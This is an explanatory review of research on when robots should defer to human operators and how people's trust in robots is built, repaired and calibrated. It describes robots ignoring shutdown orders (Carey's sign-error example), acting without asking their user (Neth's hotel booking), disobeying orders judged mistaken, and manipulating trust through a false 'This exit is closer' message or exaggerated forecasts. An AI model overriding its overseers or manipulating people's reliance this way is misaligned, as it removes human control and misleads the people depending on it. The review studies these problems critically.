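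If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that either party can safely make the whole decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Partial improvements have less predictable effects, and in some of their games, the machine defers less under the best policy when the human has more information.

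### The case against always obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot shouldn't follow every order. For example, a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders it has received to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits the estimate. If an operator has told the robot nine times to keep away from some shelves and then sends it through them, the tenth order is probably a mistake. They prove that the estimating robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person isn't perfectly rational. It gains this advantage only by disobeying. As it learns more, it comes to follow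 only the orders that are best for the person.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people can want. Suppose the operator sends the robot the long way round a room to leave a corner undisturbed for forensic investigators. If the robot's model includes only time and collisions, her order looks like a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with features missing from their model obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed.

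Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. An adequate model should nearly always pass. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying.

A test like this can't detect every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent of the total, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50 points. The average loss from this is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person could gain at best. When Carey instead hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, a cautious person can gain 0.9 points on average.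 That protection disappears if the robot can take a route where the shutdown button doesn't work.

Carey's argument for hard-coding resembles the argument for a verified supervisor. Engineers are much more likely to get one small shutdown module right than an entire model of human preferences.

A robot can also defer too little without any programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability e, asking her and doing as she says has an expected value of 40.5 − 41e. Rob should therefore book without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent.

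*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an order to shut down changes what the robot believes, which can give it a reason to comply. In Neth's example, the change in belief isn't enough to make Rob comply. With e at 2 per cent, a refusal from Alice lowers the probability that she would like the hotel from 90 to about 16 per cent. Rob expects to gain 45 if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, and Rob would book anyway if it were free to ignore her answer.

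This is reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are sound. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe without requiring engineers to specify human preferences correctly, but that specifying the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences is probably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper therefore warns against building robots on machine-learning models that don't represent uncertainty.

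The case for disobedience is strongest for a robot that has worked with the same person for a long time on similar tasks. The basement robot receives only a few orders in 100 seconds, far too few for it to detect what its model leaves out. Obeying a mistaken order to stop might make the mission fail, but ignoring a correct one could release the biohazard. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

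### Estimating how reliable a person is

The robot needs a value of e for this operator, on this task, under current conditions. Help triggers based on the robot's own uncertainty provide only the other value in the comparison. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies of robots that estimate either how far to trust others or how far others trust them. It gives the example of a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops plates, the robot could offer to carry the plates and leave the cutlery to them.

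*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a single model for both a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person. Each capability has a score from 0 to 1, and each task has a minimum score. Trust is the probability that the trustee's capabilities meet the task's requirements.

Suppose the capability is recognising objects in poor light. The robot starts with no information about the operator, so her score could be anywhere from 0 to 1. She succeeds at a task that requires 0.6, which raises the lower limit to 0.6, then fails at one that requires 0.8, which lowers the upper limit to 0.8. For a new task that requires 0.65, three quarters of the range from 0.6 to 0.8 is high enough, so the robot's trust is 0.75 and e is 0.25. In the red-shape example without delay, the robot should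 defer to her. For a task that requires 0.7, e is 0.5 and the robot should rely on its own judgement.

The model can make predictions about tasks the operator has never done, which a simple success rate can't. But two results are very little evidence for such definite limits, and one lapse of attention can shift the limits a lot. In an experiment with 284 participants, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that their model predicted people's trust across different tasks better than existing models did. They tested the robot's trust in people only in simulation.

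Workload and information can change the estimate within minutes. An operator who errs 10 per cent of the time with one clear video feed might err 35 per cent of the time while also checking images from another robot. If waiting carries a 1-point penalty, the robot should defer to her in the first case but not the second. It can also try to make her more reliable, for example by sending a closer picture with its question.

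A planner can use such estimates to choose a level of autonomy for each kind of situation. The robot might take direct orders, propose an action and wait for approval, act while the operator can interrupt, or act alone. Suppose its proposals have been right in 48 of 50 cases in good light and 30 of 50 in smoke, and the operator errs 10 per cent of the time in either condition. If all correct decisions are equally valuable, all mistakes are equally harmful, and delay does no harm, the robot should act alone in good light, where it errs less often than she does, and wait for her decision in smoke. It should still ask her occasionally in good light, or it won't find out if she has become more accurate there.

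### A policy that learns when help is useful

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that explores an unfamiliar area while an operator watches a map and can place waypoints to guide it out of trouble. The robot learns when asking for help is likely to lead to progress. The paper also cites earlier systems that choose the level of autonomy based on a model of the user's expertise, and others that model how helpful or busy people are.

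At each step, a neural network receives recent data on the robot's speed, its progress, the surrounding obstacles and the time since the last alert. One part of the network estimates the long-term value of alerting the operator and of carrying on without an alert. Two other parts predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human intervention would help, measured by the new area the robot explores afterwards. The team trained the network on records from 134 simulated missions.

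Simulations compared this policy with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10. With simulated experts, the robot explored 232 square metres under the learned policy and 199 under the fixed rule. With simulated novices, the figures were 217 and 190. A simpler rule used only the two predictions, asking for help when predicted autonomy was low but predicted helpfulness was not. It achieved more than half of the learned policy's improvement over the fixed rule.

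The team then asked 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute sessions while also checking the robot's object detections.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
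| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and a significantly lower workload than either alternative. The operators' reported trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

The policy could have learned to ask for help the robot didn't need, because an alert followed by an intervention and any measurable progress earned between 6 and 11 points in training, compared with 1 for ordinary progress. The robot might have made that progress without help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments in simulation with and without human intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which suggests that the interventions were useful on average.

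The policy doesn't yet adapt to a particular operator during a mission, and the team lists this as future work. It also determines only when to ask for advice. Once a participant placed a waypoint, the robot followed it, so the study didn't test whether a robot can recognise bad advice.

### Knowledge and authority

So far the robot has deferred because the operator's decision is likely to lead to a better result. It may also have to defer because the decision is hers to make. Suppose she orders it not to open a locked cabinet because the building's owner hasn't agreed to a search. The robot may be right that the biohazard is inside, but its estimates of p and e bear only on which choice would turn out better, not on who is entitled to choose.

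A robot that loses 5 points for overriding an order will still override it whenever it expects to gain more than 5 points, and any other finite penalty has the same weakness. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead keeps deference separate from the task. It gives the robot five values, in order of importance: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The robot compares actions on the most important value first and uses the next only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can make up for disobedience.

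Someone still has to decide whose orders the robot should follow and what those orders can cover. The toddler in the car has no authority over the driving, and an operator who may stop a robot needn't also be allowed to send it into a crowd. Her authority also doesn't make her better at identifying objects. An engineer could therefore program the robot to obey her order to stop whatever its estimate of e, but to treat her statement "that is the biohazard" as evidence that may be wrong. If she orders the robot to drive to a shape it doubts is the biohazard, it can report its doubt before it complies, so that she decides with the robot's information as well as her own.

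## Matching people's reliance to what the robot can do

Even when the robot reports its uncertainty, the operator still has to decide when to send it and when to send a person. Suppose the robot finds the biohazard in 95 per cent of familiar rooms (those like the rooms in its trials) but in only 50 per cent of new ones, while a person finds it in 80 per cent of both. If half the rooms are familiar, the operator's success rate depends on when she relies on the robot.

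| When she sends the robot | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always | (95 + 50) / 2 | 72.5% |
| Never | (80 + 80) / 2 | 80% |
| Only in familiar rooms | (95 + 80) / 2 | 87.5% |

The operator needs a separate success rate for each kind of room, and she has to recognise which kind she is facing. If she knew only that the robot succeeds 72.5 per cent of the time overall, she would never send it. If she mistakes one kind of room for the other a third of the time, she does no better than if she had never used the robot, because sending it into a new room lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points, while sending it into a familiar one raises it by only 15.

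An operator who always sends the robot may not notice that it is less reliable in new rooms. In a building where nine rooms in ten are familiar, she succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time and has little reason to change. If her next job is in a building with only new rooms and she still always sends the robot, she will succeed 50 per cent of the time.

### Evacuations on a screen

Some of the best-known evidence on overtrust comes from robots that guide people out of burning buildings. The first designs were meant to make people follow at once. *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2013) describes robots that look like official fire equipment, because people tend to obey a uniform. It gives an evacuee rough payoffs of 0 for following the robot to safety, −5 for searching alone and −20 for following the robot and staying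 in danger. By the formula used for the trust fall, the evacuee should follow only if the robot is right at least 75 per cent of the time (15/20). The paper already lists evacuees who trust the robot too much as a case to plan for.

Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked 106 people online to escape from two simulated mazes and offered a bonus of up to $1 for speed. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide, and 85 per cent used it in the first maze. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered, and others stopped in the wrong corner.

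People's reported trust in the robot did not always match their decision to use it. After a poor guide, the share who reported trust fell by 53 percentage points. Of the 30 people whose robot had wandered, only 12 said they trusted it in the second maze, but 21 used it again, several out of curiosity. Of the 30 whose robot had gone straight to the exit, 25 used it again, and three of the five who didn't wanted to try the maze themselves. The difference in use between good and poor guides was not significant.

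Participants' use of the robot matched their reported trust more closely when the stakes were higher. With a bonus at stake, use fell by 30 percentage points after one failure. When an emergency that the participant's character might not survive replaced the bonus, use fell by 50 points. Wagner and colleagues report that this larger drop roughly matched the fall in reported trust.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found the same agreement in a virtual office. A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. After direct guidance, 71 per cent followed the robot and 66 per cent said they had trusted it. After the detour, the figures were 24 and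 21 per cent. If anything, the participants who were taken on the detour gave up on the robot too quickly, since even a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will sometimes fail on its first attempt.

### Smoke in a real corridor

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar test in a real building with 26 people. The robot led each of them to a conference room, and half saw it guide them badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher made the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice. While each participant read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit the participant had come in through, and all 26 followed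 the robot.

| Setting | Relied on the robot after good guidance | Relied on it after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Virtual office fire | 71% | 24% |
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

A sample of thirteen people is enough to show a real difference from the results in the virtual office. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 79 per cent of similar people would follow a robot that had just led them the wrong way.

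The team also ran smaller studies with 16 more people. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and in one version the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three took the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues later counted 40 who followed or stood by it, one more than Robinette's total of 39.

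Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. When asked afterwards whether they trusted it, 81 per cent said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this answer from what they had just done. If so, their answer is weak evidence of what they felt in the corridor.

The main experiment showed overtrust less clearly. The back exit was real, so the 26 people who followed the robot were not following bad directions. The dark room is better evidence, but it involved only a few people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Many also told the team they hadn't noticed the exit sign. Someone who sees no alternative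 isn't choosing to trust, so Wagner and Arkin's conditions may not have held.

The virtual and real fires also differed in too many ways to identify what made people follow the robot. The virtual fire had a countdown and a printed warning that slow participants would die. The real one had smoke and a physical robot, and most of the participants were college students.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical evacuation with 14 people, but it was used to predict how evacuees move. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner knew of only one physical robot that another group had tested in an evacuation with people, and about 12 per cent of them followed it. The presence of other people may explain part of the gap.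 *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in simulations often follow the crowd instead of the robot, whereas participants in the smoke experiment faced the robot alone.

Overtrust has also appeared outside evacuations. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether figures in a simulation were enemies or civilians. Participants reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in.

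### Attention and apologies

A robot can raise trust without becoming more reliable. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for coded cubes with a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to find them. It also either followed the student, hopping when the student found a useful cube and lowering its head when the student didn't, or stayed away and did not react.

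The students then solved nine puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong. Manor and colleagues measured reliance by how many of the wrong answers each student copied, and attitude with a questionnaire about the dog's competence and reliability. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with the attentive dog scored higher on the questionnaire and copied more wrong answers, which brought them close to the students whose dog had searched well on both measures. The evidence is strong for the questionnaire (p < 0.001) but borderline for the copied answers (p = 0.05).

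The students noticed the dog's mistakes, since they rated the dog that searched poorly as less competent. The researcher had also warned everyone that the dog was still learning and might be wrong. The dog's attentiveness evidently affected the students despite this warning, but the experiment can't show whether the warning helped because every group received it.

A robot's attentiveness may matter less when its errors are dangerous. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study of older adults and a robot that dispensed medication. The participants liked the robot's friendly behaviour, but this did not make up for a mistake with their medicine.

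Apologies have a similar effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task the robot succeeded once, failed once, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before working with the robot, the students' attitude towards it averaged 65.3 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

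| Trust score | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The apology recovered 44 per cent of the loss in the first task and 38 per cent in the second. It improved how friendly and communicative the robot seemed more than how competent it seemed. But every participant received an apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or answering the same questions again. The measure closest to reliance was a yes-or-no question about giving the robot another chance. Ninety per cent said yes after one failure, and 63 per cent said yes after two.

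Robinette and colleagues measured reliance directly in the virtual office. After the detour, the robot apologised or made a promise, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the fire. Only the messages during the fire made people significantly more likely to follow the robot than no message did. The team concluded that a robot should save its apology for the next time it needs someone's trust. The evidence for waiting is better for promises than for apologies, because the early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The analysis also left out the 29 per cent of participants who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, so the effect on everyone who received one was probably smaller.

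Trust repair seems to have limits. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three failures. Kalluri also summarises a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, in which the robot's performance had a correlation of 0.60 with trust, the highest of any factor. That correlation accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in trust, which leaves room for other influences, such as apologies.

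Raising trust does not necessarily calibrate it. If the foam-brick robot is as likely to fail after its apology as before, the apology has raised people's trust without giving them a reason to trust the robot more. The increase is useful if people had become too suspicious after one unlucky failure, but harmful if the failure was typical.

### Forecasts and guarantees

Before each room, the robot can forecast its chance of success and report it to the operator, who compares it with the 80 per cent she expects from a person. The forecast could come from an analysis such as VIPARS, from trials in similar rooms, or from a learned confidence score such as VLAConf's. If the robot reports 95 per cent in familiar rooms and 50 per cent in new ones, and she uses the robot in the familiar rooms and a person in the new ones, she reaches the best result in the opening example, 87.5 per cent.

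The forecast must differ between rooms as well as be right on average. A robot that always reported 72.5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, because 72.5 per cent of its missions would succeed, but the operator would never send it. If the robot overconfidently reported 85 per cent in new rooms, she would send it everywhere and do worse than with no robot.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a robot's confidence against what happens in trials. For example, a robot might predict that it will keep at least a given distance from people in at least 95 per cent of trials. If it comes closer than that in 15 trials out of 100, it is overconfident. The paper also recommends testing with sensor noise, blocked views and conditions missing from the training data. In the basement example, engineers would have to check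 the forecasts separately in new rooms, because good forecasts in familiar rooms could hide bad ones elsewhere.

Even an accurate forecast helps only if people act on it. Participants in O'Brien and Arkin's study usually chose well when the predicted chance of success was 0 or 100 per cent, but their choices changed little between forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent. People therefore seem able to use a guarantee that predicts certain success or failure, but may need help using one that gives a probability in between.

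On this evidence, it is an untested assumption that showing someone a formal guarantee calibrates their trust. O'Brien and Arkin measured choices rather than trust, and every participant saw a prediction, so there was no comparison group that chose without one. None of the evacuation or trust-repair experiments gave participants a formal guarantee.

To test directly whether a guarantee helps people decide when to rely on a robot, researchers could give two groups the same robot, show the guarantee to only one group, and count how often each group relied on the robot when it was the better choice. Some of the test rooms would have to violate the guarantee's assumptions, so that researchers could see whether people notice when the guarantee no longer applies.

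### First sessions that show the limits

Engineers can let the operator watch the robot succeed and fail before she depends on it, instead of giving her a number. Kalluri cites a study by Desai and colleagues in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. But 20 runs in familiar rooms would not show her how the robot performs in new ones, so she should watch it in both.

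Suppose she watches ten runs in familiar rooms and ten in new ones. In the familiar rooms, the robot has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least nine times. In the new rooms, it has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least eight times, so she is unlikely to conclude that it matches a person there. A single run would be much less informative. The robot would succeed in its first new room half the time, and one operator in twenty would see it fail in its first familiar room and might reject it for the wrong reason.

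In the evacuation studies, one bad demonstration cut reliance by 47 percentage points in the virtual office but had no visible effect in the smoke. A training session could therefore appear to work when engineers test the operator at a desk but fail in an emergency. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in real emergencies, and that simulations need support from experiments in realistic conditions.

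Written descriptions are easier to provide than demonstrations. Naderi and colleagues gave participants a short document about the robot's abilities and limits before they started. Trust still rose by 11 points after one successful delivery, but the document's effect is unknown because every participant read it.

### Planning with an estimate of trust

A robot can also adapt to a particular operator's trust. It can't observe her trust, so its planner treats trust as a hidden variable and estimates it from what she does. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process to cases where the robot can't see part of the state. After each action she takes, the planner updates its probabilities for her level of trust. It then chooses the robot's next action based on how that action will affect both the task and what she does next.

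For example, an operator with high trust might take over in 10 per cent of missions and one with low trust in 60 per cent. The robot initially assigns each level a probability of 50 per cent. If the operator takes over, the probability of low trust rises to about 86 per cent (0.6/0.7). If the room is familiar, the robot might then show her its record in similar rooms. If she instead lets it drive into a new room without checking, the probability of high trust rises to about 69 per cent (0.9/1.3), and the robot might stop and warn her.

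Robinette, Wagner and Howard proposed an early, related idea in *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*. A rescue robot would predict whether a person will follow it by combining the dangers she perceives in the fire, in the robot's appearance and in its behaviour. They did not test the proposal. Kalluri credits Zahedi and colleagues with a 2023 planner that uses a partially observable model to manage a person's trust, but gives no figure for its effect on reliance.

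People may keep using a robot they do not trust, which is a problem for these planners. In the maze experiment, 10 of the 21 people who kept using the wandering robot did not report trusting it, so a planner that treated continued use as a sign of trust would have been wrong about nearly half of them. This error may not matter if the robot only needs to predict whether someone will follow it, but it does matter if the planner also tries to correct excessive trust, because the robot could start discouraging someone who is already sceptical and has no better option.

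The planner's goal also matters, because a planner rewarded for trust could favour the wrong outcome. In Kalluri's simulated teams, trust was highest, at 73.2 out of 100, in the scenario where the robot was unreliable and only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded. Trust was lowest, at 38.2, in the most productive scenario. No people took part, so these figures depend on Kalluri's assumptions. A planner for the basement should be rewarded when the mission succeeds, whether the robot or a person carries it out.

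### Calibration and manipulation

A robot that can adjust people's trust can also manipulate it. In the virtual office, one of the messages that regained people's trust was "This exit is closer," although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not check, and significantly more of them followed the robot than after a detour with no message. Robinette and colleagues present this as successful trust repair, but it relied on a false claim.

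Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more likely to follow a robot when the crowd went another way. That could save lives if the crowd is heading for a blocked exit, the robot has identified a safe one, and there is no time to argue. But a persuasive sentence works just as well when the robot is wrong, as does a fire department seal, an apology or a happy dance.

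A practical test is whether the message makes people rely on the robot more when the robot is right and less when it is wrong. An honest forecast should pass because it falls when the robot enters a new room. "This exit is closer" would fail unless the robot said it only when it was true. Engineers can run this test by including trials in which the robot is wrong, as Manor and colleagues did with their puzzles.

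A robot can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing what to show them. If a planner had the robot perform only in familiar rooms, the operator would see real performance but expect too much in new rooms. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that designers should aim to make robots trustworthy rather than trusted, which includes giving people accurate expectations of what the robot can do. A trust-aware planner would then need to report failures as readily as successes, and let the operator see when the robot has chosen an action to change how much she trusts it.

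Deception can even improve results for a while. Suppose the operator will not send the robot into familiar rooms because she doubts its forecast of a 95 per cent success rate. If it reported 99 per cent and this persuaded her to use it, her success rate in those rooms would rise from 80 to 95 per cent. But once she discovered the exaggeration, she would have no reason to believe any of its forecasts. If she then stopped using the robot, her success rate would fall back to 80 per cent, and the robot would have no credible way to tell her which rooms it can handle.
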